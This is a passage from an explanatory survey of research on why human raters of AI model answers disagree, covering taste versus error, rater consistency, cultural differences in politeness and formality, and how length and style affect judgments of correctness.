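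If hidden errors were the main cause of disagreement, experts should agree with each other more than other raters do. Nvidia's later dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial test. Raters of science and maths questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and maths, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions, so the specialists did not clearly agree more. But their questions were probably harder, and Nvidia had again filtered out much of the disagreement, which could easily hide any difference.

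Some disagreements about correctness are about how complete an answer should be. In HelpSteer2 and its predecessor, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an answer got full marks for correctness only if it covered everything the prompt required. Two raters could agree that every sentence was true but give the answer 2 and 4 because they disagreed about how much it needed to cover. A disagreement about length could then show up in the correctness scores.

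Raters also use scales differently. If a strict rater gives two answers 1 and 2 for correctness and a generous rater gives them 3 and 4, the raters are two points apart on each answer but agree about which is better. This helps explain why scores for a single answer are far apart in over 40% of cases, while only 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs count as diverging.

### Does an overall impression affect every score?

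A rater who likes an answer may give it high marks for everything, including its accuracy. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It would explain why the correctness and helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 are so similar, and why raters disagree about the two at almost the same rate.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ratings from MultiPref, whose raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. The analysis covers pairs of answers where one answer won on the component ratings, meaning it was better on at least one component and worse on none. When the winner was determined by a rater's own component ratings, that rater preferred the other answer overall in only 0.6% of cases. When it was determined by the average of other raters' component ratings for the same pairs, this rose to 28.8%. Using one other rater instead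 of an average gave a similar increase, so averaging wasn't responsible.

The 0.6% isn't surprising, since someone who thinks an answer is at least as good in every way will naturally prefer it. The 28.8% is more informative because it means raters often disagreed about the components themselves, not just about how much weight to give each one. Pan and colleagues mainly studied how language models apply scoring rules, and their result has two possible explanations. Raters may have picked a favourite first and then rated the components to match, or one rater may have noticed a mistake that another missed and marked the answer down for both truthfulness and overall quality.

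HelpSteer2 gives some reason to doubt that a halo affects every attribute. Coherence had a correlation of only 0.50 with helpfulness, complexity 0.18 and verbosity 0.06. Raters could evidently judge an answer's length without letting their opinion of the answer decide the score. A halo could more easily affect correctness, especially when a rater can't check the facts. But correctness should also be closely related to helpfulness if raters judge well, because a wrong answer usually isn't much help. A good way to separate the two explanations would be to ask one group of raters to check only the facts, and see whether they agree with each other more than raters who also give an overall score.

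Verbosity can top the list of causes of disagreement and still have only a tiny correlation, because the preferences of raters who like long answers and those who like short ones can cancel out in the average. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that raters as a group often favour longer answers, even though individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want.

### Newer datasets

HelpSteer3-Preference is much larger than HelpSteer2, with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each sample and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. However, the researchers again kept only the three closest judgments and dropped samples on which even those were more than two points apart. They said such a gap suggested that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. The dropped samples would help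 most in separating taste from error. Because of this filtering, the high kappa of 0.890 for the whole dataset is weak evidence of how often raters originally disagreed.

Kappa was a little lower for the multilingual questions, at 0.857. A different company managed the raters for these questions, and their judgments were less spread out (a standard deviation of 1.70, against 2.04 for general questions), which by itself lowers kappa. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that speakers of different languages have more varied preferences.

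Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, is more promising. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes its 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. With that many raters, researchers can distinguish a preference that nine out of ten people share from an even split, which is difficult with three or four. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing, so researchers could count the reasons people gave instead of inferring them.

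What raters disagree about also depends on how the answers were produced. Meta's researchers asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, because answers generated in the usual way tend to be alike. In their example, someone says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both answers are secular, raters can't express that preference and may choose by length or layout instead. Length and layout may therefore be prominent in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 partly because of the answers raters had to choose between.

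Current evidence suggests that length is the feature most often involved when raters prefer opposite answers, and layout is also a common cause. Before filtering, raters also gave clearly different correctness scores to about two in five answers. The reasons probably include missed errors, different standards of completeness and the influence of a rater's overall impression of the answer.

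## Does disagreement show that something is a matter of taste?

Raters often disagree about length, which is partly a matter of taste, but they also disagree about correctness, which isn't. People can also agree about taste, so the amount of disagreement about a component doesn't show whether it is a matter of taste.

| | People mostly agree | People often disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taste | Almost everyone dislikes insults from an assistant | Some people like bulleted lists and others like paragraphs |
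| Substance | Almost everyone who reads the packet gives the same maximum dose | Experts can't agree on whether a long, difficult proof is valid |

A proof is valid if each step follows from the previous ones, whatever experts think of it. If half the specialists in a field accept a proof and half reject it, some of them are mistaken, and their disagreement shows only that the proof is hard to check. People can also largely agree on a matter of taste. Nearly everyone dislikes insults, but the rare user who asks for a roast and enjoys it isn't making a mistake.

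Disagreement is still some evidence of taste. People who can easily look up a fact usually end up agreeing about it, so a disagreement that persists among well-informed raters is more likely to be about taste than one that nobody has looked into.

### How much taste people share

Research on aesthetic judgment gives some idea of how far people agree about matters of taste. Researchers typically ask many people to rate the same faces or pictures, then divide the variance of the ratings (a measure of their spread) into parts. A simple version treats each rating as a sum:

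rating = overall average + item's shared appeal + rater's generosity + rater's personal reaction to the item + noise

Shared appeal is what leads most people to rate one face above another. A personal reaction is how much more or less one rater likes a particular face than its general appeal and that rater's usual generosity would predict. To separate personal reactions from noise, researchers need people to rate the same items more than once, because personal reactions, unlike noise, should recur.

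*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) cites earlier findings that personal taste accounts for about half of the variance in judgments of attractiveness. People agree less about artworks and abstract images than about faces and landscapes. If the shared and personal parts are equally large, both follow a bell curve, and there is no noise, two people will still agree about which of two faces is more attractive about two-thirds of the time. A developer who saw that much agreement could easily mistake the question for one with a correct answer that some people got wrong.

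Higashi tested whether people differ in the direction of their preferences or only in how strong those preferences are. Using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters in total, he compared how well different models predicted the judgments of people they hadn't been trained on. One model assumed that everyone's preferences on each shared feature run in the same direction but vary in strength. Another also allowed for people who prefer the opposite of what most people like.

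Allowing opposite preferences consistently improved the predictions for artworks but barely improved them for faces. Most raters in the main art dataset leaned the same way between abstract and figurative works, but 28% leaned the other way. People agreed less about jokes than about anything else Higashi compared, yet allowing opposite preferences did little to improve the predictions there, so weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people fall into two opposed camps.

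Higashi didn't study assistants, so it's still unclear which of these patterns fits an assistant's style. If taste in warmth works like taste in faces, people differ mainly in how much they care about warmth, and a warmer answer will rarely annoy anyone. If it works like taste in art, the majority's choice gives a sizeable minority the opposite of what they want. Higashi also found that far fewer people leaned the opposite way when a different group judged the same artworks. A 60–40 split over bullets may likewise depend on who the raters are, and another group could split 80–20 over the same two answers.

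### Five reasons for a split vote

The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in assistant datasets, such as verbosity and format, mostly describe how two answers differed. They don't explain why raters reacted differently, which could have happened for at least five reasons.

| Reason | Example | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different tastes | Some raters like a chatty reply and others a brisk one | Keep both preferences, and give each user the style they like |
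| Different needs | A beginner needs every step of a recipe, while a chef needs only the quantities | Find out what the user is trying to do and what they already know |
| A mistake by some raters | Some raters don't notice that an answer gives the wrong year | Check the fact and correct the label |
| Different readings of the question | Raters have different ideas of what "helpful" means | Clarify the instructions or the prompt, then ask again |
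| No real preference | Raters have to choose between two nearly identical greetings | Let raters say they have no preference, and give these votes little or no weight |

Needs are easy to confuse with tastes because both make the right answer vary from user to user. But people can be wrong about what they need. For example, a beginner might ask for a short recipe and then burn the sauce without the detailed instructions they needed. Describing the user in the prompt should also remove much of the disagreement about needs, whereas people with different tastes will still disagree about the same user.

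Raters can also disagree because they interpret the word "helpful" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If the user has just lost their job, the first rater might choose an explanation of unemployment benefits, the second a sympathetic reply, and the third a list of things to do this week. Each could be judging accurately by their own definition. If developers then trained a separate reward model for each rater, they would be treating disagreement caused by a badly worded instruction as a difference in personality.

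Votes from people with no preference are misleading because they look like strong disagreement. If raters choose between two greetings by tossing a coin, they will split about 50–50, as people with sharply divided tastes might.

### Raters who would accept either answer

A rater can also have an opinion that the rating form doesn't let them express. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater could consider more than one rating correct. This can happen because the rater lacks context (ambiguity) or because nobody has fully defined what they are rating (vagueness). For example, "You're sick" could be an insult or a compliment, so a rater asked whether it is toxic may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, but have to choose one if the form accepts only one answer.

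In the earlier example, 100 raters chose bullets over plain text by 60 to 40. Perhaps 60 would accept only bullets and 40 only plain text. Or perhaps 20 would accept only bullets, and the other 80 would accept either and split evenly by chance. Both cases produce the same votes, but giving everyone bullets would leave 40 people with a format they wouldn't accept in the first case and nobody in the second.

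Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, nobody can work out from forced choices alone which sets of ratings people would have accepted, unless the form has an option for every possible set. A yes-or-no question about toxicity, for instance, would need a "maybe" option that raters are told to choose when both answers are reasonable. Raters could instead tick every option they consider reasonable, a selection the researchers call a response set.

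The loss matters when developers choose an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for human raters. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge that best matched people's forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the judge picked using response sets. On a task about toxic comments, the judge that ranked first by response sets ranked second to last by forced choices. However, the toxicity dataset recorded only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted another rating.

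In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local issues, such as whether private companies should use Malay. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers, and each could accept as many as they liked. They accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so a system that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded at least one other that a majority accepted.

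The 79% is little evidence that participants agreed on which answers were acceptable. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people will accept several answers when the form allows it. But participants may have accepted more answers because they were told that there was no single correct answer and that disagreement was expected. A sample of 20 is also too small to show much about Malaysians in general, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

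### Whether raters have a preference at all

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters' answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The researchers sort raters' responses into four types:

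- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values or likes, and is suitable for training. If genuine preferences differ, methods that represent several points of view make sense.
- A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot, from whatever happens to stand out. It may change with the wording or the context, so developers should ask more carefully and interpret the answer with caution.
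- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers because the task requires it. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as confusing instructions or a rater who didn't read the answer. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.

The researchers suggest telling these apart by checking whether each rater is consistent. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the order of two answers. The developer can also compare a rater's judgments on different items that involve the same value.

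The researchers tried some of this on PRISM, an existing dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater had given "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

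These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only ratings that had changed. They also judged for themselves what people could plausibly have a preference about, and decided that a greeting gave raters no basis for one. That seems too strict for questions of style, since somebody could easily prefer a brisk greeting to a cheerful one. But a person who scores the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another probably doesn't have a settled view.

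In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different words.

The paper's most prominent result is that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and, as the paper reports it, moved the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100. The second figure is the gap between the two halves of the raters, with the more consistent half scoring 13.19 points higher on average. If both halves count equally, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

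The flips are also hard to interpret. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from one half. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half changed it on 11, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the new panel is more reliable. This analysis also defined consistency differently, by how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme compared with a random selection of prompts that person had rated. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 will look inconsistent by this measure, but may just be good at telling them apart. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

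The result may not carry over to style, because it comes from judgments about harm. Most people have rarely had to judge how harmful a request about reactor controls is, but they read lists and paragraphs every day and may know quite well which they prefer. Some people, though, may care so little about layout that their choices are close to random. Researchers could find out by showing raters the same pairs of layouts twice and checking whether their choices match.

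### Four checks on a split vote

A developer can repeat and reword a question to identify answers that don't reflect a real opinion and preferences that depend on wording. They can also give raters the relevant facts and ask them to explain their choices, to find the other reasons they disagree.

Suppose ten raters judge answers to the question "When did Malaysia become independent?", an example from Chua and colleagues. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined Malaya. The raters know that the user is checking a date for a quiz, so they all have the same need in mind.

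Ten raters judge two pairs of answers. In the first pair, both answers give both dates and explain them, but one is a single sentence and the other adds two paragraphs of history. Six raters prefer the short answer and four prefer the long one. In the second pair, each answer is a single sentence that gives only one year. Six raters choose 1957 and four choose 1963.

Two weeks later, the developer asks the same raters again, and everyone makes the same choices, so probably none of them were choosing at random. But people can hold a false belief for as long as they hold a taste, so their consistency doesn't show which of the two splits comes from taste and which from a false belief.

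Next, the developer rewords the question as "In what year did Malaysia gain independence?", which means the same as the original. Nobody changes their mind, so the raters weren't just reacting to the phrasing. The developer then asks a more specific question, "In what year did the Federation of Malaya become independent?" Now nine raters choose 1957, because three of the four who had chosen 1963 were thinking of the formation of Malaysia. The split over length is still six to four.

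The tenth rater had misremembered the year, and switches to 1957 after seeing a reliable history of the country. For length, the relevant facts are what readers get from each answer, so the developer tells the raters that both answers contain the same dates and that readers of either one were equally good at giving the right date afterwards. The four raters who like the long answer still like it.

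Finally, the developer asks for reasons. Raters who prefer the short answer say they like to get the date and stop reading, while the others say they enjoy the story behind it. Neither group has made a claim that could be false. If somebody had said "The short one leaves out Sarawak", the developer could have checked that. The raters who first chose 1963 explain that Malaysia didn't exist before then, which would have revealed the two readings of the question even without the rewording.

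The disagreement over length remains after all four checks, so the developer has good grounds for treating length as a matter of taste and letting users choose. The checks resolved the disagreement over the date. The original question was ambiguous, so the best answer gives both years and what happened in each.

However, a disagreement can pass all four checks without being a matter of taste. Experts who disagree about whether a difficult proof is correct may read every page, give detailed reasons, and stick to their own verdicts however often they are asked and however the question is worded, but one side is still wrong. The checks can rule out other explanations for a disagreement, but the developer still has to ask whether the answer could be bad even if everyone approved of it.

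Failing a consistency check doesn't rule out taste either. Someone may enjoy jokes on Friday and find them irritating on Monday. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. They also warn that consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret "helpful" differently but stick to their own interpretation. To find these differences, they recommend methods such as interviewing raters, although people's explanations can also be unreliable, since a rater may think of a reason only after choosing.

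Repeating questions is fairly cheap. In an example from the same paper, a developer pays 50 cents each for 10,000 ratings, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. Revealing the facts costs more because somebody has to establish them first, so it makes sense to do it only for pairs where raters disagree. Developers who use LLM judges should repeat questions too, since *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that these judges can be inconsistent with themselves.

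## Do preferences for directness, politeness and formality differ between cultures and groups?

If raters in one country like brisk answers and users in another like deferential ones, an assistant that learns from those raters will seem rude to many of its users. The size of this problem depends on how much preferences for tone vary between groups and within them.

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, the dataset that includes the rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Researchers collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries, including samples that matched the US and UK censuses. Participants filled in a survey, then talked with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In the survey, they imagined telling an AI model how to behave and described, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and anything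 they didn't want to see. Assistants have changed a lot since then, so some of the complaints may be out of date.

### What people asked for

For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), one researcher read all 1,500 answers to that question and labelled the values people mentioned, using a list of about 50. An answer scored 1 for a value if the person asked for it, 0 if their view was mixed or unclear, and −1 if they asked for the opposite. A second person independently labelled a tenth of the answers, and the two agreed only moderately (average kappa of 0.49).

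About 22% of participants (331 people) asked for politeness, and only four asked for the opposite. Participants were much more divided on whether the assistant should seem human, which 131 wanted and 76 opposed, while 22 had mixed views. Some wanted warmth, humour and natural conversation, while others wanted the assistant to be impersonal.

This is some evidence on whether people's preferences about assistants differ in direction or only in strength, a question Higashi's work on faces and art left open. Preferences for politeness seem to differ more in strength, as with faces, since hardly anyone wants less of it, while preferences for human-likeness seem to differ more in direction, as with art. The labels are broad, though. "Politeness" covered respect, kindness and avoiding slang, and at least one participant wanted the assistant to use Gen Z slang.

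People who didn't ask for politeness may still want it. The answers averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may leave out things they take for granted.

### Gender, education and region

The researchers then used regressions to estimate how likely different groups were to ask for each value, holding the other recorded characteristics equal. Each person either asked for a value or didn't, so the coefficients convert directly into percentage points. For example, a coefficient of −0.056 for men means men were 5.6 percentage points less likely to ask for politeness.

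| Value | Share who asked for it | Group | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness | 22% | Men | −5.6 |
| Politeness | 22% | People with a graduate or professional degree | −11.2 |
| Friendliness and support | 23% | Men | −12.5 |
| Friendliness and support | 23% | People with a graduate or professional degree | −8.8 |
| Truthfulness | 49% | Latin Americans | −13.3 |
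| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 18% | People from Germanic Europe | +21.4 |
| Customisation | 12% | People from Nordic countries | +19.2 |

The gender difference in requests for politeness is small, and with the margin of error it could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. The education difference is larger. It is a drop of 11.2 points, which would halve the rate in a group that would otherwise ask for politeness at the overall rate of 22%, though the paper's appendix puts the drop at about 9 points. Men were also much less likely to ask for friendliness and support (roughly 17%, compared with 29% of everyone else).

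Region made no clear difference to whether participants asked for politeness. Those from the Middle East were about 9 points less likely to ask for it, but the margin of error runs from 20 points less likely to 2 points more likely. Age groups didn't clearly differ either. The two largest regional differences in the table were in prudence and customisation, which aren't mainly about tone. Friendliness and support is closer to tone. Participants from an unidentified Asian country were about 23 points less likely to ask for it, but the margin of error runs from 2 to 44 points less likely.

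Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this analysis exploratory, and some of the differences are probably due to chance. They tested many characteristics against 13 values and used the same answers both to choose which characteristics to include and to test them, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. Although the sample covers 75 countries, its African participants came from one country and its South American participants from two, and everyone had to be comfortable writing in English.

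### Why people soften what they say

Penelope Brown, Stephen Levinson and other linguists developed politeness theory in the 1970s and 80s. It explains why tone matters even when the content stays the same. People care about their standing with others, which the theory calls "face". A request threatens the hearer's face because it limits their freedom, so speakers often soften it.

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) gives examples from people asking an assistant about a recipe. "Show me how to chop the onions" is a direct request. "Can you show me" gives the hearer a way to refuse, and "I'm ready to start" leaves the hearer to infer that it is a request.

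How people soften what they say varies even within a language. British speakers routinely say "please" when making a request, but Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. British students tend to be deferential when they email their lecturers, whereas Australian students treat them as equals.

An assistant makes few requests, but it often has to correct people or refuse them, which also threatens their standing. Softening a correction can make it harder to understand. If a parent suggests twice the safe dose of a painkiller, "You may want to look at the packet again" is gentler than "That's too much", but a parent who isn't used to hints might miss the warning. Directness is therefore a mixed component of helpfulness. Users can choose how blunt the assistant is, as long as they still understand its corrections.

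### When formality is a rule of the language

In some languages, grammar determines part of how a speaker shows respect. Korean traditionally has six speech levels, which speakers mark mainly through the endings of their sentences. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, tested in-car assistants on the three most common:

- *Hapsyo* is formal and polite. It suits first meetings, official reports and safety alerts.
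- *Haeyo* is polite but less formal. It is common in everyday conversation, and many assistants use it by default.
- *Hae* is casual, and people use it with close friends and family.

Each model had to keep to an assigned Korean speech level in its replies. Models often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*, both of which are polite.

Human raters agreed well about whether a reply used the assigned speech level, with kappas of 0.95 for *hae*, 0.80 for *haeyo* and 0.65 for *hapsyo*. They agreed much less about whether a reply was concise, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, because raters scored conciseness on a three-point scale but gave a yes or no for speech level. A computer can partly check speech levels too. Adding a simple check of sentence endings to the LLM judges raised their average agreement with human raters from 0.69 to 0.94.

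Using the endings correctly is a matter of substance, because mixing up the levels is a mistake even if the user doesn't notice. Choosing a level is more complicated, and *LoCar* didn't test whether models could do it. A driver who wants their car to talk like a close friend can reasonably ask for *hae*. But if someone learning Korean asks for help with an email to a professor, a draft in *hae* is bad even if the learner likes it, because the professor will probably find it disrespectful.

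An assistant can't always stay neutral about formality. In Korean, for example, sentence endings express a relationship between the speaker and the listener, so a developer has to choose a default level of formality.

### American and Japanese emails

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an assistant's style doesn't match the user's culture. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American adults who worked full time to each write three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language. One asked for leave at short notice to attend a wedding, another objected to a change in how the team collected data, and the third turned down a new project.

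Participants wrote the first email without help. For the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft, then edit or ignore it. One draft was direct and the other deferential. The researchers call these styles "low-context" and "high-context", after the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between cultures that state their meaning outright and those that leave more of it implicit. The deferential request for leave apologised repeatedly and humbly asked for permission. The direct one acknowledged the short notice but said that missing the wedding was not an option.

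The researchers translated the Japanese emails into English, then measured style by counting apologies, hedges, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. When writing without AI, the Japanese participants used significantly more of these markers than the Americans.

Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers per 100 words with the direct draft than in their unaided email, but their average changed by 0.2 with the deferential draft. Americans used 4.9 more markers with the deferential draft, and their average changed by 0.5 with the direct one.

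In a study by Sakai and colleagues, on average between 87% and 95% of the words in participants' final emails came from the AI draft, whichever draft they got. The emails would therefore have roughly the draft's style, and differ most from the writer's usual style when the draft did. The study concludes that AI drafts have more influence when they don't match the user's culture, but this doesn't mean people found those drafts more persuasive.

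People may also keep a draft they don't like because editing takes effort. At the end, the researchers asked which of the two drafts felt more natural or appropriate.

| | Preferred the deferential draft | Preferred the direct draft | Both equally natural | Neither natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese (86) | 42 (49%) | 16 (19%) | 20 (23%) | 8 (9%) |
| American (89) | 20 (22%) | 27 (30%) | 36 (40%) | 4 (5%) |

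Just under half of the Japanese participants preferred the deferential draft, clearly more than preferred the direct one. Among the Americans, seven more people preferred the direct draft than the deferential one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Several features of the experiment could have affected these figures. Each participant's two drafts were for different situations, so the drafts differed in more than style. The researchers picked the drafts for maximum contrast, and everyday drafts would probably divide people less. They also analysed only participants who had generated both drafts, which was 97% of the Japanese but 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who generated neither draft said they wanted the email to be genuinely theirs.

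### How people want an assistant to talk to them

The email experiment was about messages to a boss, whose reaction matters as well as the writer's, so it doesn't show what tone people want from an assistant in conversation. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI, and most of the evidence is about attitudes and trust.

*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared about 750,000 posts from American Twitter users with about 200,000 from the Chinese platform Weibo. The posts date from 2017 to January 2023, so they mostly concern older assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Among the posts the researchers could sort by topic, 44.2% of the American ones were about getting tasks done, such as setting an alarm, compared with 10.9% of the Chinese ones. Social exchanges,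 such as joking or flirting with the assistant, made up 3.7% of the American posts and 16.8% of the Chinese ones.

Chinese users may therefore have welcomed a chattier assistant, but the posts are indirect evidence. People don't post about everything they do with an assistant, and the products on sale in the two countries differed. Microsoft's XiaoIce, a virtual companion, for example, appeared only in the Chinese data.

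Earlier experiments with robots, which Liu and colleagues summarise, also had inconsistent results. In one, German participants preferred a robot to express disagreement explicitly, while Chinese participants preferred it to be implicit, as Hall's distinction would predict. In another study, Americans liked robots more when they looked more human, while Japanese participants liked them less. But a third found that a more human appearance made Americans less comfortable and didn't have that effect on Japanese participants. Generalisations such as "Japanese people like human-like machines" are therefore not a safe basis for designing an assistant.

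### From a group to one person

Even a real difference between groups may be little help in predicting what an individual wants. In PRISM, 22% of people asked for politeness, and the rate was 5.6 points lower among men than among everyone else. If men made up half the sample, about 19% of men and 25% of everyone else asked for it. Most people in both groups didn't, so a developer guessing whether a particular person had asked for politeness would do best to guess "no" whatever the person's gender.

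The same figures show how much of the variation lies between the groups. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variance that group membership explains is:

share = (gap / 2)² / (p × (1 − p))

Here p is the overall proportion who asked for the value. With a gap of 0.056 and p of 0.22, gender explains about 0.5% of the variance in who asked for politeness. For friendliness and support, where the gap is 0.125, it explains about 2%. Nearly all of the variation is among people of the same gender, although some of it is noise from the short answers and the labelling. Most Nordic participants did not ask for customisation, even though the gap for them was large.

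People from similar backgrounds also talk to assistants in very different ways. Elsweiler and colleagues analysed 30 conversations in which native English speakers from the UK and the US followed recipes with an assistant's help. Sixteen participants were terse, often typing just "next". Seven were polite and appreciative, six were moderately polite and asked a lot of questions, and one was extremely polite and apologised to the assistant. The sample is small, and people don't necessarily want an assistant to match their own tone.

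### Stereotypes and defaults

If an assistant guesses people's preferences from their nationality, those who differ from their compatriots get the wrong style and may resent being judged by where they come from. Sixteen of the Japanese participants in the email study preferred the direct draft, so an assistant that gave every Japanese user the deferential draft would have been wrong about all sixteen.

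But giving everyone the same style is also a guess. The preferences in the email study can be used to compare three policies. A draft counts as suitable if the participant preferred it or found both drafts equally natural.

| Policy | Suitable draft | Less preferred draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct draft for everyone | 99 of 175 (57%) | 62 (35%) |
| Deferential draft for everyone | 118 (67%) | 43 (25%) |
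| Deferential for Japanese users, direct for Americans | 125 (71%) | 36 (21%) |

Matching drafts to nationality works best, but only slightly better than giving everyone the deferential draft. In this sample, the choice of default matters more than adapting to the user's country. That might not hold for messages to friends or for a different mix of nationalities.

One of the two errors may also do more harm than the other. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a Japanese employee risks offending a superior with an email that isn't polite enough, whereas an American who is too polite loses little. They didn't test this, but if true, it is another reason to start with the more deferential draft when writing to a boss.

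An assistant can also spread a dominant culture's default style among people who wouldn't have chosen it, because they keep so much of what the assistant writes. Sakai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI suggestions led Indian participants to adopt American patterns of writing. Adapting to the user's language reduces this risk without requiring a guess about nationality, and models already do it to some extent. When the researchers prompted three models in Japanese, the drafts contained 10.5 markers of deference and indirectness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 with English prompts.

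The language of a request is a better guide to tone than the user's nationality because the recipient probably shares that language's conventions. People still vary within those conventions. Gender is too weak a predictor of who wants politeness to be worth using. Nationality may be a reasonable basis for a first guess when drafting an email to a boss, but if a Japanese user deletes the apologies from one draft, the assistant should include fewer in the next.

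## Does style change how correct an answer seems?

Preferring a blunt or a deferential tone is a matter of taste, but giving users the style they prefer may do harm, because tone, length and layout can affect whether readers notice that an answer is wrong. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in answers, and by varying the style of answers and fact-checking the results.

### Planted errors

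In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The rest had the facts right but the spelling or grammar of someone still learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

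A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs and could call a tie. Twenty experts, all with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4 also served as a judge. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo works like the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

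| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct facts but bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, and their ratings imply that the long answer would win about 58% of the time. Experts preferred the short correct answer, which would win about 69% of the time based on their ratings. GPT-4 penalised major errors heavily, but still rated answers with major errors above answers with bad grammar. It also rated answers with three minor errors above short correct ones.

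Preferring the longer answer can be reasonable, since a 50-word answer may leave out something useful. But advice to drink ten cups of coffee is still bad, however much detail comes with it. The experts' ratings are imprecise, because some kinds of answer appeared in only about 28 of their comparisons.

Wu and Aji then asked GPT-4 and the crowdworkers to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped GPT-4, whose accuracy ratings were now much higher for short correct answers (1158) than for long ones with three minor errors (993). It didn't help the crowdworkers, whose accuracy ratings were almost the same for short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955). They probably missed the errors, rather than noticing them and deciding that length mattered more.

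### Confident wording

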